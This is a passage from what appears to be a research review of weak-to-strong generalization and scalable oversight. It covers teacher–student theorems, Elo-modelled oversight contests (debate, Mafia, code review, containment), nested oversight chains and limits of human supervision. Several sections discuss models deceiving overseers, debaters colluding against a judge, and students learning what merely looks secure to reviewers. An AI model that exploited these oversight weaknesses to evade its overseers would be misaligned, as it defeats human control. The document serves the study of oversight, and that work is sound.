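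A second version of the theorem allows the truth to lie outside the set, at a squared distance ε, and adds a term proportional to √ε. If ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, which is as large as the teacher's whole error in the example above. The theorem can therefore fail to guarantee anything useful even when the student can represent the truth quite well.

Charikar and colleagues tested the relationship by predicting physical properties of molecules, such as solubility, with a full-size BERT model as the student and much smaller ones as teachers. The students' gains over their teachers closely tracked how much the two disagreed, but the exact inequality did not hold. On one dataset, all eight students had errors 0.04 to 0.17 above the inequality's upper limit, and their total errors were about 1.1 to 1.2.

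An overseer can measure disagreement without knowing any correct answers, but must also know that the student is capable of learning the truth before using the theorem to guarantee a minimum gain. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that an 8-layer network taught a 2-layer one, the disagreement matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same happened with the 8-layer network as the student when they cut the pretraining data from 20,000 examples to 1,250, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one. A large disagreement can mean either that the student has discarded the teacher's errors or that it has failed to learn what the teacher got right.

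The student's error falls with a better exponent than the teacher's only if the student removes a growing share of the teacher's error as the data increase. In the opening example, the second student removes 94% of it at a million examples and 97.5% at a hundred million. The disagreement theorem does not give the conditions under which this share grows.

### Imperfect labels can beat correct ones, but only by a constant factor

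*High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) derives the best possible teacher for a student that is a ridgeless linear regression with more coefficients than examples. It compares a student trained on n of the teacher's labels with the same student trained on n correct labels, so the baseline is the strong ceiling rather than the teacher.

Such a student learns best from a teacher that exaggerates the strongest patterns in the data and plays down the faintest ones, rather than from correct labels. The student has too few examples to determine all its coefficients, and its preference for small ones distorts the result. The teacher's exaggerations and omissions compensate for that distortion. Even a teacher that lacks the faintest features, but is right about the rest, can produce a better student than correct labels do. The effect disappears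 once the student has more examples than coefficients.

The advantage doesn't grow with more data. Ildiz and colleagues assume that the strengths of the features and the signal both fall off as power laws, and that label noise is small enough not to dominate. They prove that even the ideal teacher doesn't change the error's scaling exponent under these assumptions. In the case they plot, the error falls as n^(−0.5) with either kind of label, so using a hundred times as many examples cuts it by a factor of about ten.

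Designing the ideal teacher also requires knowing the truth. In an image recognition test, Ildiz and colleagues used three small networks to teach a much larger pretrained one. The students beat their teachers but did worse than the same network trained on correct labels.

### When the student's error falls faster than the teacher's

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the student's scaling exponent can be better than its teacher's. The teacher is a random feature model trained by ridge regression on n examples with noisy ground-truth labels. The student is a model of the same kind, trained only on the teacher's predictions for new inputs. Each model has its own width and ridge penalty.

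The mechanism is easiest to see when both models are very wide. The penalty then determines how many directions, or independent patterns in the data, each model effectively fits. Each fitted direction adds roughly 1/n to the variance, and leaving directions out adds to the bias. The table shows a case with a million examples, calculated from the exponents that Wu, Chen and colleagues derive, with all constants set to 1.

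| | Directions fitted | Error from bias | Error from variance | Exponent of total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, penalty too small | 4,000 | under 0.0000001 | 0.004 | −0.4 |
| Student, larger penalty | 250 | 0.00002 | 0.00025 | −0.6 |
| Student, best penalty | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.67 |
| Student, penalty too large | 16 | 0.004 | 0.00002 | −0.4 |

The first two rows have the same exponents as the opening example. The teacher fits 4,000 directions, and most of its error is noise from its training labels, spread over all 4,000 directions. A student that fits only 250 directions picks up a sixteenth of that noise and loses very little signal. If the penalty is too large, the student loses so much signal that its exponent is no better than the teacher's.

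What a student can gain depends on how its teacher went wrong:

- If the teacher is already optimally tuned, no student can have a better exponent. In the table, such a teacher would itself fit about 100 directions.
- If most of the teacher's error is variance, some choice of width and penalty always gives the student a better exponent.
- If most of the teacher's error is bias, the exponent improves only under narrow conditions. The student has to be wider than the teacher, and the strength of the signal has to fall off quickly enough from strong patterns to faint ones.

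The student's error can fall at the best possible rate even when the teacher's error does not shrink at all. Suppose the teacher fits as many directions as it has examples, say a million. Its variance stays constant as the data grows, but that variance is spread across all million directions, so a student fitting 100 directions picks up only about a ten-thousandth of it. The student then gets the best exponent that any method could guarantee from the teacher's original examples, provided the signal does not fall off too quickly.

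The student can improve the exponent because the teacher's predictions still contain the information from a million correctly labelled examples, and the student fits that information again with a better penalty. The teacher is "weak" only because someone tuned it badly. For the exponent to improve, the teacher has to fit more directions than the student, and with unlimited labels the student has to be the narrower model. In weak supervision of a superhuman model, the student would instead be the larger model.

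The bias case is closer to that situation, since it requires a wider student. It also works when the teacher's training labels contain no noise. But "bias" here means all the error that would remain without label noise, and part of that error depends on which random features the teacher got. The conditions for improvement hold only where this part dominates the teacher's bias. So the student is again removing random error, here from the teacher's architecture rather than its data.

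Wu, Chen and colleagues simulated one teacher dominated by variance, one dominated by bias and one optimally tuned. The measured errors closely followed the predicted rates in all three cases.

### Squaring the teacher's error

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a case where random features are the only source of random error. The teacher is a random feature network of limited width that fits unlimited correctly labeled data as well as its width allows. The student is infinitely wide and starts from zero. It trains on the teacher's outputs and stops early.

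If the student stops training at the right time, its error is about the square of the teacher's, with both errors measured relative to that of a model that always answers zero. Ignoring constant factors, a teacher with 1% error would produce a student with roughly 0.01% error. Once the teacher is wide enough to learn the task, its error is inversely proportional to its width, while the student's error is inversely proportional to the square of the teacher's width, so the exponent doubles.

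Here, early stopping lets the student learn the task while picking up few of the teacher's errors. The student learns broad patterns before finer ones, and a narrow teacher's errors are mostly in the finest patterns it can represent. If the student trained forever, it would reproduce the teacher exactly. Zeinalpour and Najafi found the same kind of effect when the student had few labels, so a penalty, an early stop and a shortage of labels can all limit how much of the teacher's error the student absorbs.

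Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that the student's error cannot fall faster than the square of the teacher's error, because it is at least three quarters of that square. Under this bound, if the teacher's error is 90%, the student's error cannot be below 61%. They conclude that a strong student cannot turn a teacher that is barely better than chance into a good model.

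This doesn't contradict the claim that a student can succeed when its teacher's error never shrinks, because the bound of Medvedev and colleagues assumes a teacher that could not reduce its error by scaling all its predictions down. A very noisy teacher could, so the bound doesn't cover it. The limit applies when only the student's features are pretrained, but not when fine-tuning starts from a pretrained output layer.

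The quadratic gain requires a target made up of patterns of a single fineness and a teacher wide enough to learn them. The formulas also rest on an unproved assumption that the network's features behave like Gaussian random variables. Simulations with 8, 16 and 28 input dimensions agree with the formulas, but the theorem applies in the limit as the number of dimensions goes to infinity.

Two examples show how the gain can shrink. In both, the target is mostly a coarse pattern with a small finer one added, and d is the number of input dimensions.

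| | Teacher cannot learn the finer pattern | Teacher can learn both patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's width | d³ | d⁵ |
| Teacher's error, up to a constant | 1/d | 1/d³ |
| Square of the teacher's error | 1/d² | 1/d⁶ |
| Best student's error, up to a constant | 1/d | 1/d⁵ |

In the first example, the teacher's error shrinks as d grows, but only because the finer pattern makes up less of the target. The student never learns that pattern, and its gain is at most a constant factor. In the second, the student takes so long to learn the finer pattern that it also copies some of the teacher's errors on the coarse one. Its exponent still improves, by a factor of 5/3 instead of 2. Oliveira and Paquette also show that the best stopping time depends on the target, which an overseer would not know.

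### Do the results conflict?

Wu, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Ildiz and colleagues' negative result to the ridge penalty. Wu and Chen's mechanism does require the penalty, but the two groups also study different questions. Zeinalpour and Najafi point out that Ildiz and colleagues measure improvement over direct training on the target, not over the teacher.

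| | Student compared with | What increases | Can the exponent improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ildiz and colleagues | The same student trained on correct labels | The student's examples | No |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues | Its own teacher | The teacher's correctly labelled examples | Yes, unless the teacher is optimally tuned |
| Oliveira and Paquette | Its own teacher | The teacher's width | Yes, it can double |

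A student can therefore have a better exponent than its teacher without having a better one than its ceiling. Wu, Chen and colleagues' theorem supports this, since the best exponent for a student equals the best exponent for a teacher trained directly on the correct examples. Weak supervision can recover an exponent that a bad teacher lost, but it can't improve on that best exponent.

This limit would be acceptable for oversight. If a student's error fell as fast under human supervision as it would with correct answers, the two errors would never differ by more than a constant factor. But the theorems guarantee this rate only for certain kinds of teacher error.

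### Random and systematic mistakes

Averaging the three predictions of 10, 12 and 14 gives 12, which removes all the scatter but leaves an error of 4. Averaging a thousand more predictions of the same kind would not reduce that error. Weak supervision has the same limitation. Oliveira and Paquette conclude that a student can suppress its teacher's variance but cannot recover what the teacher could not represent.

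*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a single theory of linear regression that covers both weak teachers with strong students and the reverse. The theory splits the student's error into parts due to noise in the teacher's training, a mismatch between what the two models can represent, and the student's own training. A student under a weak teacher can filter out the noise, but what the teacher can't represent limits how good the student can get. A strong teacher's labels are cleaner than real data, so the student can learn faint patterns that noise would otherwise hide.

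Human raters make some random mistakes, such as misjudging an answer when they are tired, and a student will largely ignore these. Having several people rate each answer also reduces them.

Now suppose that all raters prefer longer answers, whether or not they are better. Length is a simple, strong pattern, so a student would learn it early. A penalty or an early stop severe enough to remove it would probably also remove much of what the student was supposed to learn. Adding more raters who share the preference would not help. The disagreement theorem would not guarantee any gain either, because a student that can represent the preference for length can match the ratings exactly.

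People can also make systematic mistakes because they all miss something, such as a kind of security flaw that no reviewer recognizes. A student that starts from zero cannot learn about the flaw from the reviewers' labels. A pretrained model might already represent it, and theories of latent knowledge address this possibility. These theorems don't establish how much human error is shared in this way, which is an empirical question.

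### How far these models are from language models

The main reason to take the results seriously is that fine-tuning may be close to linear regression. Wu, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which language model fine-tuning approximately followed kernel regression, which is linear regression on a fixed set of features. In this view, pretraining supplies the features and fine-tuning only weights them.

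The approximation leaves out a lot. The models here predict a single number under squared error, while language models choose between answers or write text, and Charikar and colleagues say that their theorem does not cover classification. The students in the exponent results also start without any knowledge of the task. *From Linear to Nonlinear* notes that most theory of weak-to-strong generalization concerns abstract frameworks or linear and random feature models. Its own analysis goes further, but only to a two-layer convolutional network that learns its features during training.

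"Strong" also means something different in these models, where a strong student has more random features or just a better penalty. A language model is strong mostly because of what it learned in pretraining.

The exponents are hard to apply to other problems because they depend on how quickly the strength of the features falls off and how the target is distributed among them. Wu, Chen and colleagues estimated both for a standard set of handwritten digits, where the correct answers were available, but an overseer who does not know the target could estimate only how quickly feature strength falls off.

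The law that Bao and colleagues fitted to language models does not test these predictions either. Its exponent of −0.30 describes what happens as the student grows with the number of training problems held fixed, while the theorems of Ildiz and of Wu, Chen and their colleagues apply as the number of examples grows. To test the theorems on language models, researchers would have to vary the number of labels over several orders of magnitude and compare the slopes for the teacher, the weakly supervised student and the same student trained on correct answers.

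## How does the chance of successful oversight change as the gap widens, and do intermediate steps help?

Oversight becomes less likely to succeed as the gap widens, and intermediate steps help only under certain conditions. In the main attempt to fit curves to this relationship, the overseer's estimated chance of success is between 9% and 52% when the overseen model is 400 points stronger on a common rating scale. Splitting the gap into smaller steps raises that chance if success falls steeply with the gap and oversight is almost certain to succeed at each small step. Training through chains of intermediate models improved results on chess puzzles, made no difference on reward modelling, and did slightly worse than direct supervision in mathematics.

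The students in the experiments and theorems so far may copy their teachers' mistakes, but they have no reason to mislead their teachers. A very capable model might have such a reason, and supervision would then depend on whether the overseer notices being misled.

### Oversight as a contest

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) treats oversight as a game between two language models, an overseer and an opponent that tries to get something past it. Neither model is trained during the game. Each model in the study plays both roles against the others, which produces a table of win rates.

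The researchers summarise the table with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

| Overseer's rating compared with the opponent's | Chance that the overseer wins |
|---|---|
| 400 points higher | 91% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 200 points lower | 24% |
| 400 points lower | 9% |
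| 800 points lower | 1% |

Each model gets two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, because a model may be better at spotting deception than at deceiving, or the other way round. The fitted ratings are the ones that best reproduce the observed win rates.

The study also measures each model's general capability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. These ratings are convenient but imperfect. Engels and colleagues suspect that a few models have high ratings because people like their style, not because they are more intelligent.

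### How general ability turns into skill at a task

The model's central assumption is a simple relation between general ability and skill at a particular game, made up of three straight pieces:

- Below some level of general ability, a model can't really play, and its rating in the game stays flat at a low value.
- Above that level, its rating rises in a straight line. The slope is the number of points it gains in the game for each point of general ability.
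- Once the model plays as well as the game allows, its rating is flat again.

Engels and colleagues tested this on a counting game unrelated to oversight. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The starting player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping on 6, 11 and 16. Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs competed. All three pieces appeared in the results, as the weakest models often broke the rules, those in the middle improved steadily, and the strongest had found the winning strategy and could not improve further.

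In an oversight game, the overseer and its opponent have separate slopes, and the one with the steeper slope benefits when both models improve equally. Suppose the overseer's slope is 0.8 and the opponent's is 0.3. If both models gain 100 points of general ability, the overseer gains 80 points in the game and its opponent gains 30, so the overseer gains 50 points relative to its opponent. With the slopes reversed, it would lose 50 points relative to its opponent.

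This comparison is relevant when AI systems oversee other AI systems. But a human overseer does not gain 100 points when the next model comes out, so with human oversight only the opponent's slope matters. People's chances of successful oversight fall with each stronger model if that slope is positive, and stay the same if it is zero.

### Debate and Mafia

Debate came close to the favourable case. Two debaters argued for opposing answers to a question over three rounds, and then a judge that could not see the answer's source text picked one. The debaters counted as the opponent, so the overseer won when the judge was right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong, judges improved with general ability while the debaters' rating stayed roughly constant.

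A stronger model argues the correct side better as well as the wrong one, which makes the flat line for debaters less surprising. The result is still good news for the method, since more persuasive debaters did not make the judge's job harder overall. But the evidence is thin, with only 20 questions from each dataset. Two other datasets gave similar results, one of them with more noise, and on a fourth neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

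The setup also assumes that the debaters oppose each other. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true.

The game Mafia also gave an encouraging result. Five villagers, who play the overseer's part, try to identify the one Mafia member among the six players. Each night the Mafia member eliminates a villager, and each day the players talk and then vote on whom to remove. Ratings rose with general ability on both sides, but faster for the villagers, so general ability improved detection more than deception. Engels and colleagues tested only this arrangement, and they expect that a second Mafia member or a mix of strong and weak villagers could change the slopes.

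Engels and colleagues also ran a simulated containment scenario and a code-review game. The overseer's slope was again steeper in the containment scenario. In code review the opponent's slope was steeper, although overseers started with an advantage. Whether the slopes favour the overseer therefore depends on the game, so a developer would have to measure them again for any oversight method it planned to use. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for methods in which the overseer starts ahead and has the steeper slope.

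### Splitting the gap into steps

Bootstrapping is an old proposal for wide gaps. People would first align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align a more capable one, and continue upwards. Engels and colleagues use the name "nested scalable oversight" for the version with contests, in which each successfully overseen model becomes the overseer of the next.

The calculation uses the two slopes and two gaps. The general gap, G, is the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final model. The task gap, D, is the difference in their ratings at the game. Suppose both slopes are 1, G is 500 and D is 300.

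If the final model had the same general ability as the overseer, it would be 500 points weaker in the game, putting it 200 points behind the overseer instead of 300 ahead. The game therefore gives the overseer a 200-point advantage over an equally able model, enough to win 76% of the time.

1. In a single step, the overseer is 300 points behind, and its chance is 15%.
2. With one intermediate model halfway up, the general gap in each contest is 250. Subtracting the 200-point advantage leaves the overseer 50 points behind, which gives it a 43% chance. Both contests have to succeed, so the total is 0.43 × 0.43, or 18%.
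3. With two intermediate models, the general gap in each contest is 167, and the overseer is now 33 points ahead. It wins 55% of the time, but three wins in a row happen only 16% of the time.

For n equal steps and slopes of 1, the general formula is

chance of success = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n)

Each extra step makes the individual contests easier for the overseer but adds another chance to fail. Even with a tiny gap at every step, the overseer in this example would win only 76% of contests, so a long chain is almost certain to fail at some step. The result is very different when the game favours the overseer more strongly, as in the last column below. There, the general gap is 1,500 and the task gap is 500, which gives the overseer a 1,000-point advantage when the two sides are equally capable.

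| Steps | General gap 500, task gap 300 | General gap 1,500, task gap 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 18% | 65% |
| 3 | 16% | 85% |
| 5 | 11% | 92% |
| 10 | 3% | 93% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 91% |

In the second case, the general gap is three times as wide and a single step almost always fails, but a chain of ten steps usually succeeds. The results differ because an overseer beats an opponent of its own level 76% of the time in the first case and 99.7% of the time in the second.

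If equals are evenly matched, splitting the gap never helps. With y = 10^(G/800), one step then succeeds with probability 1/(1 + y²). Two steps succeed with probability 1/(1 + y)², which is 1/(1 + 2y + y²) and always smaller. When the overseer has an advantage of A points between equals, two steps are better than one only if

10^(G/800) × (1 − 10^(−A/400)) > 2

With an advantage of 200 points, two steps are better than one only if the general gap is more than about 373 points. If the general gap is below about 241 points, two steps are never better than one, however large the advantage.

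Engels and colleagues derive the best number of steps for two extreme cases. If the task gap is at least as large as the general gap, meaning the overseer has no advantage over a system of equal general ability, a single step is always best. If the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number is about one step for every 174 points of general ability, or eight or nine steps for a gap of 1,500 points. They considered only equally spaced steps, so a sequence with better-chosen spacing might do somewhat better.

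### What the fitted curves predict

Engels and colleagues then applied the formula to the curves from their four games. The conference version of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (NeurIPS 2025) reports the chance of success with the best number of steps when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer: 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for code review and 9.4% for the containment scenario. A revised version gives slightly different figures, ranging from 9.8% to 51.4%.

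A judge could score 50% in debate by tossing a coin, so although debate's predicted success rate is much higher than the rest, the fitted curves predict that listening to the debate barely helps the judge at this gap. The Elo formula also allows predictions below 50%. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a blog post by the same team, reports that the chance of success in these games falls to nearly zero at a gap of around 1,000 points. For debate, that can't be right unless the debaters can make judges do reliably worse than guessing.

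A more basic problem is that the Arena ratings listed in the post run only from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two of those models are more than 274 points apart. Any estimate at 400 points assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond the data and that neither side levels off, although the three-piece model includes levelling off. These estimates are best read as an illustration of how such a forecast would work. The ordering of the games has more support than the percentages because it depends on measured slopes and starting points.

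The listed models are also old. The strongest is a version of GPT-4o, and nobody seems to have refitted the curves to 2026 models. Newer models would cover a much wider range of ability and could show whether debaters' performance stays flat as their ability grows, or whether the tested debaters were too weak to mislead a judge.

Engels and colleagues want numbers like these because other dangerous technologies have numerical safety standards. They cite the US requirement that a nuclear reactor's risk of core damage stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. An overseer would need a lead of 1,600 rating points to fail only once in 10,000 contests. Oversight also has to work repeatedly. If each round carries a 1% risk of an irreversible failure, the chance of avoiding one drops to half after 69 rounds.

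### What the contests leave out

Engels and colleagues never ran a chain of oversight steps. They measured single contests and multiplied the results, which assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the next. In a real chain, a model that evaded its overseer could oversee the next model less strictly, or an early success could make later ones more likely. They say such dependencies could make errors grow or shrink.

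Engels and colleagues also used ordinary models as opponents and prompted them to deceive, since many were proprietary and the team could not train them to do it. They acknowledge that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. A model that has practised against a particular overseer would probably find weaknesses that a prompted one misses, which would make the estimates too optimistic.

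The calculation for nested oversight also assumes that after each success, the overseen model can be trusted to oversee the next one. But an overseer that catches a model hiding something has a reason to distrust it. Someone would then have to retrain or replace the model and establish that the result is trustworthy before oversight could continue. The games cover only detection, and retraining could fail even when detection succeeds.

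### Chains in training

Training experiments have tested chains of supervision, though with students that weren't trying to deceive their supervisors. Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping on their chess puzzles, where a small model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next, with two intermediate sizes before the final student. This recovered more of the performance gap than direct supervision, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with the chain as the gap grew, whereas it had levelled off under direct supervision.

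In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping improved results only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because chess was the only one of the three settings where PGR fell as the student grew. They conclude that this simple form of bootstrapping will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao and colleagues repeated the test with on-policy distillation. They applied reinforcement learning only to the smallest model, which had 0.5 billion parameters and was the first teacher. The best version of each student then taught the next one. The longest chain ran through models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and others skipped some of these sizes. Five chains used ordinary distillation and three used the contrast objective,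 which rewards what reinforcement learning changed in the teacher.

| Student | Ordinary, direct from the 0.5B teacher | Ordinary, through a chain | Contrast, direct from the 0.5B teacher | Contrast, through the full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.4% | 60.4% | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| 7B | 72.7% | 70.0% to 71.3% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 14B | 77.7% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Every chain ended below direct supervision by the smallest model, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. The differences are small, and with one run per pair, any one of them could be chance. But they all go in the same direction, although the chains share some early stages and so are not fully independent. It is hard to read the table as support for intermediate steps.

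The intermediate teachers scored much higher than the original one. After learning from the 0.5B teacher, the 1.5B model scored 53.0%, compared with the teacher's 39.8%. Yet the 3B student did worse when taught by the 1.5B model than by the 0.5B one. Bao and colleagues suggest that this may be because each stage passes on only part of what the first teacher learned from reinforcement learning, so less of it reaches the final student. This explanation agrees with the finding of Li, Zuo and colleagues that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it has something new to teach. The 1.5B model's extra points came from its own size and pretraining, and the 3B student already had more of both.

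### When an intermediate step should help

A small calculation shows when a chain would help. Suppose the first teacher scores 40%, and three successively larger models have ceilings of 55%, 70% and 85%. The largest model can learn from the first teacher either directly or through a chain of the other two.

| How PGR changes with the gap | PGR over one size step | PGR over all three at once | Largest model, direct | Largest model, through the chain |
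|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 40% | 10% | 44.5% | 67.4% |
| Stays the same | 40% | 40% | 58.0% | 67.4% |
| Rises | 20% | 50% | 62.5% | 55.7% |

In the first two rows, the chain raises the score from 40% to 46%, then to 55.6% and finally to 67.4%. The first row resembles chess, where direct supervision across a wide gap recovered very little of it. The last row resembles the language tasks and Bao and colleagues' mathematics problems, where larger students recovered a larger share of the gap. Direct supervision already worked across wide gaps in those tasks, so a chain could add little.

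The middle row is harder to reconcile with the experiments. PGR on reward modelling was roughly flat, so by this arithmetic a chain should have helped, but it didn't. One reason may be that PGR was so low. With a PGR of 10% for every gap, the chain in this example would gain only about 4 points, or less if the total gap were smaller than 45 points. A preliminary experiment could easily miss a gain that small.

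The arithmetic also assumes that a model that reached 55.6% by learning from a weaker one teaches as well as any other model with that score. Bao and colleagues' chains suggest that it teaches less well. Their fitted law, in which a larger teacher needs a higher score to be equally useful, gives a rough estimate of the loss. For a 3B student, the 1.5B model would have needed to score about 56% to be as useful as the 0.5B teacher, but it reached only 53.0%. The same model scored 63.6% after its own reinforcement learning, which would have been more than enough. Since Bao and colleagues used some of the chains to fit the law, this calculation describes the loss but doesn't independently confirm it.

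An intermediate step is therefore worth adding when direct supervision recovers much less across the whole gap than across part of it, and the intermediate model loses little of the original signal. Similarly, intermediate steps help in the contests only if the chance of success falls steeply as the gap widens and an overseer almost always beats an opponent of nearly its own level. A mediocre step in a training chain only lowers the next teacher's quality, but losing one step in the contests means that oversight has failed.

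Chains outside the laboratory would probably lose more at each step, because Bao and colleagues used problems with known answers to pick the best version of each student as the next teacher.

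## Do results from pairs of models carry over to humans supervising superhuman models?

Results from pairs of models probably carry over only in part. They show that a student can outperform a flawed teacher if it already has the relevant knowledge and doesn't simply learn to predict the teacher's mistakes. Both conditions may be harder to meet when people supervise a superhuman model. The fitted laws also use scales that don't include human supervisors. In addition, a method that worked well on small models gave no clear gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

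### Human errors may be easy to copy

Burns and colleagues named two main ways in which their experiment differs from the real problem, one of which they call imitation saliency. A large model has probably had little reason to learn what a much smaller model would answer, so pretraining gives it few features that would help it copy the smaller model's labels. But it has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and to predict that writing it has to learn something about what people believe and the mistakes they make.

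Suppose people label programs as secure or insecure and always miss one kind of flaw. The student could learn to recognise secure programs, or programs that look secure to a human reviewer. The two rules agree on every program without the flaw, and where they differ, the labels match the second rule. When the teacher is a small model, the student would have to work out what looks secure to that model, whereas it may already have learned from pretraining what looks secure to a human.

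The closest thing to a test is the 2023 experiment in which every question included the teacher's verdict and PGR fell almost to zero. That case is extreme because the student only had to read the verdict to imitate the teacher. It is more encouraging that larger students copied fewer errors, but those errors came from small models rather than humans.

Models may also make more human-like mistakes as their training data grow. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, cites previous work that found an early trend of this kind in image classifiers. A model that already shares its teacher's mistakes doesn't have to learn them from the teacher's labels, and the labels wouldn't correct them.

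### Knowledge that people have already written down

The other difference is pretraining leakage. The students in these experiments were pretrained on text by people who do the tasks well, so the weak labels may only need to elicit what the students learned from it. No such text exists for superhuman knowledge. Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge might be more latent, and therefore harder to elicit.

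Earlier results suggest that leakage helps. On many language tasks, five examples in the prompt brought the largest models close to their fine-tuned accuracy. A mathematics model related to those used to study the on-policy distillation law could complete more than half of one benchmark's problems from memory.

One theoretical result also depends explicitly on pretraining. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes a task that depends on an easy pattern and a hard one, which the teacher can't learn. The theorem assumes that the student has already learned the hard pattern from pretraining on other tasks that need it. The teacher's labels then teach the student the easy pattern, so it ends up with both, though it can forget the hard one if it trains on those labels for too long. The need for pretraining fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the earliest versions of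 a large model failed to beat their teachers.

But the student doesn't have to get its knowledge from human text. A superhuman model might learn by practising against an automatic checker, or from data that nobody has annotated. The image experiment by Burns and colleagues is a small test of this. The two student vision models were pretrained on unlabelled images, so pretraining hadn't shown them the right answers, and both still beat their teacher, AlexNet.

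That is good evidence that elicitation can work without leaked answers, though only for easy knowledge. The categories were things people can see in a photograph, and people had selected the photographs to show them. A model may not represent as clearly whether a long program has a hidden flaw.

### When teacher and student make the same mistakes

A teacher's usefulness also depends on how its mistakes overlap with the student's. Goel and colleagues measured this with four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. Each of the 12 pairs trained on 15 of the language tasks from 2023, using the confidence loss, which makes 180 runs. Before each run, the researchers calculated how similar the two models were:

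similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. If each answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of the questions (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because they exceed the expected 82% by 9 points out of a possible 18. Goel and colleagues' version of this measure, CAPA, uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer rather than only the top answer.

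Students gained more from teachers that were less similar to them. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, so similarity alone accounts for about 72% of the variation in gains, but much of that overlaps with the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. When the researchers controlled for this difference, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation.

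The average accuracies show how much the students had to gain:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also learned everything the teacher knew | 89.2% |

The "strong" students started 4 points below their teachers, because the teachers, though smaller models, had already trained on the tasks. A superhuman model would instead start ahead of the people supervising it, at least on the tasks people worry about most.

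Goel and colleagues then looked for the source of the gains. On questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time, which they attribute to elicitation. It was also right on 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong, which they attribute to knowledge passed from the teacher.

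The second attribution is too generous, because two training runs of the same model rarely fail on exactly the same questions, so the student would have got some of these right without help. Judging from the table, such questions also made up only about 3% of the total, compared with about 10% for the other group. By that estimate, elicited knowledge added about 7 points to the student's accuracy, and the teacher's extra knowledge about 1 point at most.

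Similarity also distorts evaluation. In another experiment, nine language models judged answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

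This problem may get worse as models become more capable. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, even after adjusting for the overlap expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests of models released by early 2025.

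The trend is a problem for plans to replace human supervisors with AI ones, since several AI overseers may all miss the same thing. For human supervisors, much depends on how far their mistakes overlap with the student's. If a superhuman model fails in unfamiliar ways, people may catch errors that another model would miss, and their labels may add more. An overseer could roughly gauge the overlap by counting disagreements with the model, but could not correct the count for chance without knowing how accurate both of them are.

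### People do not fit on the scale

The fitted laws describe teachers with numbers, and it isn't clear what numbers a person would get. The law for on-policy distillation uses the teacher's parameter count as well as its score, so a person's score would not be enough. The contest model of Engels and colleagues uses a general ability rating based on the same votes that rank chatbots.

People's abilities are also uneven. A reviewer may know exactly what a client wants from a program but be unable to follow the code, while a small model from the student's own family is mostly a worse version of the student. A scaling law that describes a supervisor's strength with a single number can't represent the reviewer's mix of strengths and weaknesses.

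Human mistakes tend to be systematic as well. Goel and colleagues cite research in which recruiters preferred candidates with knowledge and skills like their own, a bias similar to that of AI judges. They also point out that human annotators sometimes share AI judges' preference for longer answers or answers in certain positions. In the regression theorems, a student could filter out a teacher's random errors but not systematic ones.

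Scaling laws that hold the teacher fixed may overestimate how well humans can supervise AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems erodes the skills people need to oversee them. It draws on research in several fields that found automation harms critical thinking, and on reports from overseers who struggled to stay engaged. Current products come with instructions to check agents' work, but with almost none of the tools users would need to do so.

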